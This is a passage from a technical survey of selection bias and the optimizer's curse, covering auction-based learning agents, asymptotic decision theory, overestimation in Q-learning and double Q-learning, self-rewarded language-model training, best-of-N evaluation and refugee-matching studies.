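The rounds that a hypothesis wins are its selection event, so this limits how much its bids can overestimate the reward on average when the agent follows it. If the first hypothesis wins 500 of the first 1,000 rounds, its average overestimation in those 500 rounds is at most $7.485/500=0.015$. For any hypothesis that keeps winning a fixed share of rounds, the limit approaches zero.

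This is close to consistency conditional on selection, but it's weaker in several ways. It rules out bids that are too high on average but not bids that are too low. It also does little to prevent overbidding by hypotheses that rarely win. The hypothesis that promised 0.9 for an option worth 0.3 won seven of the first 1,000 rounds, and its bids in those rounds were too high by 0.21 on average. This excess doesn't shrink with time, because the hypothesis can win only by bidding more than 0.5. But those seven rounds add only 0.0014 to the average excess over all 1,000 rounds. The correction for portfolios has a similar weakness.

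Errors within one selection event can also cancel out. A hypothesis that wins 500 rounds with bids of 0.3 and receives 0.5 each time gains 100. It can then lose this 100 by bidding 1 in 200 rounds where it also receives 0.5. The limit on its account doesn't prevent this, but competition makes it difficult, because another hypothesis that promises 0.5 for the same option will outbid it in the early rounds.

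The auction changes only how much a hypothesis can bid. Unlike the correction for portfolios, it never changes the hypothesis's promised rewards or recommended actions. If every hypothesis on the list recommends bad actions, the agent will learn to expect little reward from them, but it won't find a better action.

### Slow learning and low estimates

Both criteria concern the long run, so an agent can do badly for any finite number of rounds and still meet them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Their agent must converge to treating unpredictable digits of π as even bets, but it may treat them differently at first.

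The choice of allowances determines how slow the learning can be. A hypothesis that has never won can bid 0.5 only after its allowances add up to 0.5. With the schedule above, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. The agent could use allowances that shrink more slowly, such as $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ after round $n$. This schedule also satisfies both conditions, but it weakens the limit on overestimation.

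| Allowance after round $n$ | Limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until the fifth hypothesis can bid 0.5 | Rounds until the tenth can |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n\,i^2)$ | 0.012 | about 151,000 | about $3\times10^{21}$ |
| $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ | 0.10 | 49 | about 660 |

An agent that gives more money to unproven hypotheses finds good ones sooner, but it also pays for more false promises.

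The estimate in a single round can be far off. In the example with a common payoff, the payoff averages 0.94 when both models have a high signal, but the winning bid might be only 0.1 if both have just lost most of their money. The bid depends on the models' recent luck as well as their forecasts, so the agent's estimate in any particular round isn't reliable enough to compare with an outside offer.

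Estimates can also stay too low forever. In the simplest case, the agent has a short list of hypotheses, and the only one that recommends an option worth 0.6 promises a reward of 0.5. A longer list would probably include a hypothesis that promises 0.6, but even a complete list doesn't guarantee accurate estimates if the rewards depend on what another agent does.

For example, suppose two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct two agents that cooperate in nearly every round, always estimate their reward at 0.5, and meet both criteria. In a few rounds, one agent tests a hypothesis while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.7 then earns nothing, and one that recommends defecting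 earns 0.3. Each agent can therefore keep rejecting both hypotheses, even though it earns nearly 0.7 on average.

The paper presents this kind of cooperation as an advantage of the theory, since many other learning rules always end up defecting. But the example also shows a gap in the coverage criterion. A promise of 0.7 for cooperating is right in nearly every round, yet the agent rejects it because of tests in unrepresentative rounds. The criterion allows this because it lets the agent decide which of the rounds with a matching choice count as tests. The agent has less freedom in the auction, where every round that a hypothesis wins counts.

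The theory also gives no guarantee about regret, unlike the results for swap regret in earlier sections. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes the first option could always have earned more by taking the second, but it would get nothing if its program switched. Both criteria lead the agent to take the first option.

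Minimizing regret can even lower the reward. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses the first of two options with probability $p$. The first option gives a reward of $\frac14+\frac p2$, and the second gives $\frac p4$ more than the first. An agent that always chooses the first option gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that never chooses it gets 0.25 and has no regret.

### Following the most optimistic model that fits experience

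Asymptotic decision theory is an earlier attempt to design an agent that learns from its choices without having to experiment at random. Its agent also chooses according to the highest promised reward, but uses a different test to decide which promises to believe.

The agent has a finite list of world models. Each model $F$ takes any policy $\pi$ and gives the payoff $F(\pi)$ that the policy would earn if the model were right. The agent can also enter its own program into a model to get the model's prediction of the agent's own payoff. It often can't compute these payoffs exactly, so it estimates them with the method from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

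A model passes the check against experience if its prediction for the agent is close to the payoff $U$ that the agent actually expects to receive:

$$\big|E[F(\text{agent})]-E[U]\big|<\delta.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ shrinks to zero over time. For each model that passes, the agent finds the policy that would do best if the model were right. It then follows the policy with the highest predicted payoff. If the actual payoff is lower than the model predicted, the model is less likely to pass the next check. An overoptimistic model should therefore lose its influence after the agent has followed its policy for a while.

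*Where does ADT go wrong* criticizes the theory but credits it with solving a hard problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. In one version, the agent receives \$1,000 if it chooses the second of two options. It also receives \$1 million times the probability that a weaker predictor assigned to its choosing the first. An agent that learns from random experiments finds that the second option always pays \$1,000 more, because the predictor can't foresee the experiments. So the agent learns to choose the second option, the predictor learns to predict this, and the agent gets only \$1,000. An agent that compares whole policies can find that always choosing the first option would earn \$1 million.

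Optimism fails badly if the list of models is infinite. Suppose the agent can press a button, and every press so far has given it an electric shock. One model predicts that the button will give one shock and then a reward of 1 forever, another predicts two shocks first, another three, and so on. After 50 shocks, the agent has ruled out the models that predicted fewer than 50. But the model that predicted exactly 50 also predicts that the next press will give a reward of 1. There is always another such model, so the agent keeps pressing.

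The auction limits this loss even with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose a shock counts as a reward of zero, and the first hypothesis on the list recommends taking a sure 0.5 and promises that reward. Any other hypothesis has to bid more than 0.5 to make the agent press the button, and it loses the whole bid when the shock comes. Over 1,000 rounds, all the other hypotheses together receive 4.8 in allowances, which is enough for at most nine presses. New hypotheses can keep promising that the shocks are about to end, but they come later on the list and have much smaller budgets.

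Another problem is that the check tests a model's prediction for the agent as a whole, while the agent acts on the model's prediction for one particular policy. *Where does ADT go wrong* proposes checking the prediction for the policy the agent finally selects. The paper's example doesn't support its objection, because the misleading model would fail the original check once the predicted payoff didn't arrive. But the objection turned out to be right in another case.

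*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) returns to a conjecture from its author's earlier post that, if the models meet a certain fairness condition, the agent will do as well in the long run as if it had used the true model from the start. The paper concludes that the conjecture is false as first stated and gives the game of chicken as a counterexample.

In this game, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets 0.8, one who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and both get 0 if neither swerves. The agent plays against an exact copy of itself and has two models of the game. In the copy model, both drivers use whatever policy the agent picks, so the best policy is to swerve 90 percent of the time, which earns $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.9=0.81$. In the other model, only the agent's own policy changes, and the opponent continues to act as the agent usually does. Going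 straight is then best if the opponent swerves more than 80 percent of the time.

Both models correctly predict what happens when the agent plays itself, so both always pass the check. If the agent always followed the copy model, its opponent would swerve 90 percent of the time. The other model's promised reward for going straight would then be 0.9, and the agent would switch to that model. But if the agent always followed that model, the opponent would go straight too often for the promised reward to stay that high, and the agent would switch back.

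The agent ends up following the copy model in about 90 percent of rounds and the other model in about 10 percent, and it can't predict which it will follow. Its opponent swerves in 81 percent of rounds, so both models promise 0.81. But the agent and its opponent run the same program and follow the same model in every round. When they follow the other model, both go straight and crash. The average payoff is therefore $0.9\times0.81=0.729$.

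The selection bias is therefore 0.081, and it never goes away. It comes entirely from rounds when the agent follows the second model, where the promised reward is 0.81 and the actual reward is zero. The check doesn't detect the bias because it compares averages over all rounds, and both models correctly predict that the agent will earn 0.729 overall.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* repairs the theory with two stricter checks. One compares predicted and actual payoffs separately for each model that the agent might follow. The other compares the payoff a model predicts for its best policy with the payoff it predicts for the agent in the rounds when the agent follows that model. Both multiply the difference by the probability of following the model, so that unreliable predictions about very rare choices don't matter. In the game of chicken, the second model's promised payoff is off by 0.81 in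 10 percent of rounds, so the weighted difference is 0.081, which fails at any smaller tolerance.

The post proves that, with these checks, the agent's average shortfall relative to the true model's best policy approaches zero. The proof requires a finite list that includes a true model that passes both checks. It also requires the agent to learn accurately, on average, what it will earn and what the true model's best policy would earn.

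Extending the proof to a list that grows over time is still difficult. As the list gets longer, the tolerances have to shrink faster, because small errors in many models could otherwise add up. But if they shrink too fast, the true model may also fail the checks, since the agent's estimates of that model's predictions are never exact. According to the post, the largest obstacle seems to be guaranteeing that the true model passes.

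## Learning systems trained on their own highest estimates

An agent that uses the auction compares each promise with the reward that follows. Many learning systems instead train partly on their own highest estimates. An inflated estimate for one action then becomes the training target for another, so the error spreads.

The best-known example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The system moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the system moves its estimate part of the way towards the target

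$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The learning rate determines how far the estimate moves. Only the $r$ in the target comes from experience, and the rest is the system's own estimate of the payoff from the action it rates highest in the next state.

### How the error moves backwards

Suppose a system can stop and collect 0.5, or continue for no immediate reward to a second state with three actions, all worth zero. If its estimates for those actions are as noisy as those in the earlier example of three worthless options, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Without discounting, this is also the average target for continuing. The system therefore learns to value continuing at 0.85, so it continues and receives zero instead of collecting 0.5.

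Averaging over many visits doesn't help if the estimates in the second state stay equally noisy, because every target has the same upward bias. The error can also grow as it passes back to earlier states. Suppose three actions lead to the second state, and each estimate has its own standard normal error on top of the inflated target. The highest of the three estimates is 1.69 on average, and the system passes that figure back to the state before.

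Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz identified this bias in 1993, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Q-learning still finds the right values eventually if the system keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably, because the bias disappears along with the noise. But this can take a very long time.

### The roulette experiment

Van Hasselt (2010) demonstrated the problem in *Double Q-learning* with a simulated roulette table. The system could make any of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table, which paid $0. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, and after each bet the system returned to the same table. The discount factor was 0.95.

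With a learning rate of $1/n$ on trial $n$, Q-learning valued all the bets at between \$22.63 and \$22.67 after 100,000 trials, each of which updated every action. A rate of $1/n^{0.8}$, which gives early trials less influence, produced values between \$9.58 and \$9.64. In both cases, a system that followed its estimates would always have chosen to bet rather than leave the table.

The range is narrow, so the error didn't come from a few lucky bets. If a bet on a single number wins on the first trial, it earns \$35, and the next target for every bet then includes 95 percent of that. Once all the bets are overvalued by \$20, each new target is still overvalued by \$19. With a learning rate of $1/n$, halving values of about \$22 would take roughly 400,000 times as many trials, even without new noise pushing them up.

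Some systems deliberately start with high estimates so they will try unfamiliar actions. Van Hasselt points out that overestimation in Q-learning is different, because it can persist for actions the system has tried many thousands of times. In roulette, an initial estimate of zero was already optimistic.

### One set of estimates to choose, another to value

Van Hasselt's remedy, the double estimator, divides the experience between two sets of estimates, A and B. Set A picks the action that looks best, and set B supplies its value. Let $a^*$ be the action that A picks and $\mu_a$ the true value of action $a$. If B's estimates are unbiased and independent of A's, then

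$$E[B_{a^*}]=E[\mu_{a^*}]\le\max_a\mu_a.$$

The equality holds because A's choice is independent of B's errors. A may choose an action because it overestimates that action's value, but B is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. Managers use the same principle when they value a chosen project with a second, independent study, and researchers use it when they split the sample in an experiment.

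With the three worthless actions, the double estimator correctly averages zero. But if A sometimes picks an inferior action, the double estimator's average falls below the best action's true value. Suppose the second state has two actions worth 0 and 1, and every estimate in both sets has an independent standard normal error. A picks the better action 76 percent of the time, so B's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.76. That equals the average true value of the actions A picks, but it is lower than the best action's value of 1. A's own highest estimate would average 1.20.

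The underestimate can also lead to bad decisions. Van Hasselt's system chooses actions using the average of the two sets, which is less noisy than either one. In this example it would pick the better action 84 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.84. But if stopping gave a reward of 0.8, the system would stop, because its target for continuing averages only 0.76.

Double Q-learning applies this to every update. A coin toss decides which set of estimates to update, A or B. To update A, the method finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, then uses B's value for that action in the target. To update B, it reverses the roles. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning, without significant underestimation.

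In a small maze with very noisy rewards, double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly any closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. A learning system can therefore make better decisions without assessing itself much more accurately.

### What changed with neural networks

A table of estimates is impractical when there are too many states, as in a video game. In 2015 researchers replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), that learned to play Atari games. Double DQN, which followed in 2016, chooses an action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy.

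*Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) uses a standard version that refreshes the older copy every 7,500 updates. The two networks therefore share much of their training and many of their errors, so the copy's estimates aren't independent. The paper compares this version with methods that train two sets of estimates, each of which values the other's choices, using either two separate networks or a single network with two outputs.

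The researchers tested the methods on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. They regularly paused training to let the system play, and compared its estimates with the rewards it then collected. Double DQN overestimated the most. The network with two outputs usually overestimated slightly less, while the two separate networks mostly underestimated. Both new versions scored better than Double DQN overall, but the network with two outputs had the best median score, so the method with the least overestimation didn't clearly perform best.

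Another common remedy is to make the estimates deliberately pessimistic. In tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, many systems train two networks and use the lower of their two values as the target. If the errors are independent and standard normal, the lower value is 0.56 too low on average for an action picked in advance. This downward bias offsets some of the upward bias from choosing the highest estimate, but the two needn't be equal.

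*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses a newer variant, in which networks predict a whole distribution of future rewards and the method discards the largest values before computing the target. Performance fell substantially without this step. Researchers still study large sets of actions, as in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), partly because the bias grows with the number of options.

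### Language models that reward their own answers

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. When the correct answers are not known, developers can base the rewards on the model's own answers. In one common method, they sample many responses to each question, treat the most frequent answer as correct, and reward every response that gives it.

If a system trains on its own most frequent answer and that answer is wrong, training makes the answer more frequent and so more likely to win the next vote. This is similar to the error in Q-learning, because the system selects an answer by its own confidence and then treats that confidence as evidence that the answer is correct.

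Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure three aspects of this problem:

- Reward noise is the average absolute difference between the reward a response gets and the reward it deserves.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward the model would have given on its own. It equals 1 when a model relies entirely on its own vote.
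- Symmetry bias compares the ratio of missing to undeserved reward with the ratio that would result if errors were unrelated to correctness. A negative value indicates too much undeserved reward.

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Nine responses give the same wrong answer, four give the right answer, and three give other wrong answers. The vote rewards the nine and withholds reward from the four, so 13 of the 16 rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.81. On a second question, 12 of the 16 responses are right and all the rewards are correct. Half of the 32 responses are right, so unrelated errors would produce a ratio of 1. The actual ratio over both questions is $4/9$, or 0.44, which gives a symmetry bias of −0.56.

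Undeserved rewards lowered accuracy more than missing rewards did. Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems, using the majority vote to assign rewards and the true answers to correct some of them. Without corrections, the model's accuracy was 57.6 percent. Correcting 10 percent of the undeserved rewards raised it to 66.6 percent, correcting half to 83.1 percent, and correcting all to 96.0 percent. Restoring every missing reward but leaving the undeserved ones raised it to only 74.8 percent.

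Removing undeserved rewards works so well because it keeps the model from learning wrong answers. If the majority is wrong and its reward is removed, every response to that question gets zero. The training method learns only from differences between responses, so the model learns nothing from that question. The comparison doesn't show that each undeserved reward does more harm than each missing one, because a wrong majority usually produces more undeserved rewards than missing ones. But in a separate experiment that held the total reward noise constant, accuracy was also lower when undeserved rewards made up most of that noise.

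### What a second model adds

Tan and colleagues propose training several copies of the model and pooling their votes. The standard version has two copies that give eight responses each, so the total is still 16. The copies train on different questions, which makes their errors less alike. The reward blends the majority verdict with each answer's share of the vote, giving more weight to the majority when the copies are confident. The method also discards some responses before training and merges the copies into one model at the end.

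The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Questions with at least one right answer in eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judges its own responses | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Each answer's share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier method without correct answers | 35.3 | 51.2 |
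| Two copies | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The two copies came close to the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. But every method using self-generated rewards reduced the share of questions that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts. These models had become more consistent, but they could not solve more of the problems.

The gap is larger on the arithmetic problems, where four copies reached 71.5 percent accuracy and training on correct answers reached 93.2 percent. One model's majority vote reached 57.4 percent, and pooling the votes accounted for most of the improvement over that, since it alone raised accuracy to 67.6 percent.

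An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. The copies start out identical, and in the main experiment the vote of two copies was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. Each copy also contributes half of the vote that determines its own rewards, so the method separates choosing from valuing less completely than double Q-learning does. When the pooled majority was wrong, discarding responses reduced the reward noise from 65.5 percent to a still high 50.5 percent. Using more copies didn't help much either. With the total number of responses fixed, accuracy was 37.6 percent with four copies and 37.2 percent with eight.

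### Estimating the value of the best of N answers

A system can also use a high score without training on it. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers, a separate model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grows, the highest score rises, but the quality of the returned answer may fall because the system increasingly selects answers that the scoring model overrates.

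*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true value of this procedure from past data. For each past question, the developer has one ordinary answer and knows its true reward, such as whether it was correct. The developer can also draw more answers from the model, but doesn't know their true rewards or how likely the model was to write them.

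The scoring model only determines which answer wins. A separate predictor estimates the winner's reward, and the known rewards correct the predictor. If $\hat y_{\text{win}}$ is the predicted reward of the winner, $y$ the known reward of the past answer and $\hat y$ its predicted reward, the estimate is the average over all questions of

$$\hat y_{\text{win}}+w\,(y-\hat y).$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that best-of-$N$ sampling returns that past answer, divided by the probability that a single draw does. It depends only on the answer's rank. If a share $p$ of fresh answers score lower and there are no ties, then $w=Np^{N-1}$. With $N=4$, an answer that beats 90 percent of the others has a weight of 2.9, and a median answer has a weight of 0.5. The developer can estimate $p$ by drawing more answers and scoring them.

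Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are plain and 10 percent are flashy. Users approve of 60 percent of the plain answers and 20 percent of the flashy ones. The scoring model always scores flashy answers above plain ones. The predictor correctly predicts 60 percent approval for plain answers but predicts 90 percent for flashy ones.

The highest-rated of four answers is flashy 34.4 percent of the time, so the predictor's average forecast of the approval rate is $0.656\times0.6+0.344\times0.9=0.703$. Its forecasts for flashy answers in the past data are 0.7 too high. Flashy answers make up 10 percent of that data and have a weight of 3.44, so the correction is $0.1\times3.44\times(-0.7)=-0.241$. The corrected estimate is 0.462, which is the true approval rate. Generating only one answer would have given a higher approval rate, 0.56.

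The correction works for any predictor, however inaccurate. The weights turn an average over ordinary answers into an average over winners, so the second term equals the winners' true average reward minus their predicted average. Adding the first term, which is that predicted average, leaves the true average. Like the correction for portfolios, the method adjusts predictions using outcomes, but it gives more weight to the cases that are more likely to be selected.

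### The cost of removing the bias

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics problems, with three language models and two scoring models. At $N=256$, the uncorrected predictions were off by between 1.3 and 9.7 percentage points on average. The corrected estimates had an average bias of at most 0.8 points.

However, in all six combinations the corrected estimates had a larger typical error in a single run, because they varied much more. The best of 256 answers is usually one that a single draw would rarely produce, so a few past answers receive most of the weight. As a result, the 3,973 questions provided only about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 75 to 90 percent of runs.

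Choosing the $N$ with the highest estimated value also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, even if each estimate is unbiased. With one language model and a poor scoring model, a single answer ($N = 1$) was best, but choosing the $N$ with the highest corrected estimate made the system worse in 73 percent of runs and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points on average.

A more cautious rule uses more than one answer only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement. The intervals account for the developer comparing several values of $N$. The rule reduced the harmful choices to 14 percent of runs and the average loss to 0.19 points. Its theoretical limit of 5 percent applies only with enough data. Caution also reduces the gains from a good scoring model. In the most favourable combination, the cautious rule gained 20.6 points over a single answer, while choosing the highest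 estimate gained 22.9.

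## Refugee matching: large reported gains where none were possible

Developers who estimate the value of best-of-$N$ sampling can correct their predictor because they know the true rewards of past answers. Many researchers who evaluate data-driven decisions skip this step and report the gain their model predicts. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on such decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade and found that all but two relied on the model's own predictions.

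Their main example is refugee resettlement in the United States, where agencies decide which city each arriving refugee will live in. Family ties or special needs determine the city for some refugees, but the agency can choose freely for the others. Many agencies record whether each refugee has a job after 90 days, and in 2018 Kirk Bansak and others proposed using these records to choose better placements. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems, in which a model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each city and an optimizer then finds the placements with the highest total predicted chance.

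The 2018 study trained a separate model for each place. Sending a refugee to the place with the highest predicted chance of employment therefore means choosing the model with the highest forecast, unless that place is full.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained the models on earlier arrivals, then used them both to reassign later arrivals and to predict the employment rate under the new placements. They compared this prediction with the actual rate under the old placements and reported gains of between 40 and 75 percent. Narges Ahani and others used a similar method in 2021 and reported gains of roughly 20 to 40 percent.

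Each refugee lived in only one place, so nobody can look up what would have happened to them elsewhere. Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) point out that there is no known correct assignment to compare the recommendations with.

### Four reasons for trusting a predicted gain

Bastani and colleagues list four common justifications for reporting the gain that a model predicts:

1. The model is accurate and calibrated, and it gives similar results when retrained.
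2. Past placements were random, so refugees in different places are comparable.
3. The model family is correctly specified, meaning that it includes the true relationship.
4. The researchers split the sample, using one part of the data to choose placements and another to evaluate them.

Accuracy and calibration are measured as averages over past placements, but the optimizer chooses new placements and favours those where the model's prediction is too high. Suppose there are 43 places of equal size, and every refugee has a 34 percent chance of finding work in any of them. Each place's model makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The highest of the 43 predictions is then about 20 points too high on average, so the predicted employment rate under the optimizer's assignment is about 54 percent, a predicted gain of nearly 60 percent.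 But the models' errors raise the average squared error by less than 4 percent, because most of it comes from the uncertainty over whether any one person finds a job.

Random placement makes refugees in different places comparable, but it doesn't provide more data about small places. Even a correctly specified model may need far more data than the researchers have. Sample splitting can remove the effect of chance errors, as it does in double Q-learning, but it doesn't help if both models make the same error for the same reason.

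### A model that leaves something out

A model that is too simple can make the same error however much data it has. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment $t$, such as a dose of fertilizer, that can take any value from 0 to 1. The yield rises in proportion to the dose until it reaches 1 at dose $t_0$, then falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum dose.

Researchers have unlimited data on randomly chosen doses, with no noise, and fit a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line is

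$$\hat f(t)=\frac{1+t_0}{2}\,t.$$

If $t_0$ is 0.98, the slope is 0.99. The model recommends the maximum dose and predicts a yield of 0.99, but the actual yield is zero. Yet the model's average squared error over past doses is only 0.0066, and it explains 92 percent of the variation in yields. If the researchers split the data, both halves give the same line, so the second model also predicts 0.99.

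This model is only roughly calibrated, although Bastani and colleagues call it calibrated because it is so accurate. In the highest tenth of doses, the forecasts average 0.94 and the yields average 0.87. A calibration plot would show this gap, though a reader might not think it serious. Only the maximum dose receives a forecast of 0.99, so exact calibration would have ruled out the error.

Such a sudden collapse is unlikely in practice, as the paper acknowledges. But a model of refugees' employment has to cover many combinations of age, education, country of origin and place. If it is too simple, it will overestimate employment for some of them even if it is right on average, and the optimizer will favour those.

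### How a penalty makes two models share an error

Correct specification doesn't solve the problem when data are limited. Models with many coefficients can fit noise, so researchers often use regularization, which penalizes complexity. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes a model in proportion to the sum of its squared coefficients. This makes the estimates more stable but can bias them in the same direction in every sample.

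The paper's example has two towns, A and B. Each refugee has a characteristic $x$, such as a measure of work experience, drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the simplest case, the outcome is $x$ plus standard normal noise in both towns, so placement makes no difference. The model has coefficients for living in B, for $x$, and for any additional effect of $x$ in B. Their correct values are 0, 1 and 0.

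Suppose past placements were random, but 99 percent of refugees went to B. In B, only the sum of the last two coefficients matters, so 1 and 0 fit the data there no better than 0.5 and 0.5. Only the few refugees in A provide evidence about which is right. The penalty favours the even split, because $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is half of $1^2+0^2$. If the penalty is strong enough, the model chooses a nearly even split and makes these predictions:

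| Refugee's $x$ | True average outcome in either town | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Recommended town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | A |

The model recommends B for everyone with a positive $x$ and A for everyone else. With an exactly even split, the predicted average outcome is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}=0.20,$$

but the true average is zero. The predictions for people sent to B are right, so the whole error comes from people sent to A, where the model has little data. For the same reason, the error hardly shows in the historical data. It adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error, compared with 1 from the noise.

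Splitting the sample would work if there were no penalty. Suppose each half of the data contains 1,000 refugees, ten of them in A. Without a penalty, each model's estimate of the effect of $x$ in A is noisy but right on average. The model that chooses the placements predicts a gain of about 0.11, entirely because of noise. The second model's errors are independent of the first's, so on average it correctly predicts no gain. With a strong penalty, both models split the effect almost evenly and predict a gain of nearly 0.2. The second model's agreement doesn't confirm the gain, because both models are wrong for the same reason: they have the same penalty and too little data from A.

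More data would eventually correct the error if A's share of refugees stayed the same and the penalty weakened. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's curse disappears with unlimited data when the model family is correct. The error persists in their proof because A becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

The example also lets the optimizer send half of all refugees to A. If A could take only 1 percent of them, the false gain would be about 0.013. A single small town therefore can't produce a large false gain, but a national network of many small places might.

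All four justifications hold in this example, but none guarantees that the model is accurate for the placements the optimizer chooses. Such accuracy requires consistency conditional on selection, which the researchers can check only against the outcomes of refugees who received those placements.

### A simulation in which placement couldn't matter

Bastani and colleagues then tested the problem on synthetic refugees. They drew characteristics such as age, education and country of origin from the distributions in the 2018 study. They assigned these refugees at random to 43 places, in roughly the proportions that the study had reported, and set each refugee's chance of finding work to

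$$\tfrac12\,(\text{effect of the refugee's characteristics})+\tfrac12\,(\text{effect of the place}).$$

Places differ, but each one adds the same amount to every refugee's chance of finding a job. Suppose two refugees have effects of 0.2 and 0.6, two places have effects of 0.1 and 0.5, and each refugee's chance is the average of their own effect and their place's. One assignment gives the refugees chances of 0.15 and 0.55, and the other gives them both 0.35, so the expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way. As long as every place is filled to capacity, no assignment can do better than a random one.

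In each test, the researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees and reassigned 1,000 others. They tried three kinds of model:

- LASSO, a penalized regression that sets many coefficients to zero, similar to the one Ahani and others used.
- Honest random forests, which average many decision trees and use separate data to build each tree and make its predictions.
- Gradient-boosted trees, which add many small trees together, as in the 2018 study.

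The LASSO model was misspecified, but the tree-based models had no obvious misspecification. The researchers found all three well calibrated and fairly accurate.

According to the paper, the model-based methods produced stable estimated gains of around 60 percent, although the true gain was zero. The bias was moderate for LASSO and the random forests and extreme for the boosted trees. The researchers warn against choosing a method based on these results, because LASSO and the random forests had larger biases in other settings.

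They also repeated a check that Ahani and others had used as evidence of robustness. The check retrains the model on 250 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the refugees in the training data, and uses each new model to evaluate the original placements. For LASSO, the false gain was at least as large with the retrained models as with the original. For the boosted trees, it was smaller but still large. For the random forests, it mostly disappeared, but in other versions of the simulation the random forests' estimates were sometimes much too high or too low.

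This is good evidence against using the bootstrap to confirm a predicted gain. It's weaker evidence about sample splitting, because the bootstrap samples all come from the same 33,000 refugees and so share many chance errors. The argument that independent samples can also fail rests mainly on the two theoretical examples.

### Evaluating placements by observed outcomes

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) evaluates an assignment without using a model's predictions. It looks only at refugees whose actual place happens to be the one the optimizer recommends. If a refugee had a 1 in 43 chance of being sent there, that refugee's outcome counts 43 times. Let $A_i$ be refugee $i$'s actual place, $g_i$ the recommended place, $Y_i$ the outcome (1 for a job and 0 otherwise) and $\pi_i$ the probability of the actual placement. The estimated number of jobs is

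$$\sum_{i\,:\,A_i=g_i}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This estimate is right on average if the probabilities are known and every recommended placement had some chance of happening. Like the model-based estimates, it also assumes that one refugee's chance of work doesn't depend on where the others go. That assumption could fail if the optimizer sent many people with the same skills to one city.

In the simulation, IPW was unbiased, but its results varied too much to be useful. With 43 places of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would happen to be in their recommended place. If about a third of them have jobs, their employment rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 24,000 test refugees, nearly as many as the researchers used for training.

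Bastani and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to train a model that looks accurate but not enough to check the placements it recommends. The model's precise estimate then seems more convincing than the noisy estimate from actual outcomes, even though only the noisy one is unbiased.

Their simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report gains as large as the published ones even when no gain is possible. They don't claim that the earlier placement methods were ineffective, and the simulation doesn't test whether better placements were possible for the real refugees.

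### The reply with real outcomes

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on the 2018 study, tried to answer that question in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, using the 2018 data, models and placements. They used IPW and a variant, augmented IPW, which corrects the model's predictions with weighted outcomes, as the best-of-$N$ estimate does. The weight is $1/\pi_i$ for refugees who had gone to their recommended place and zero for everyone else.

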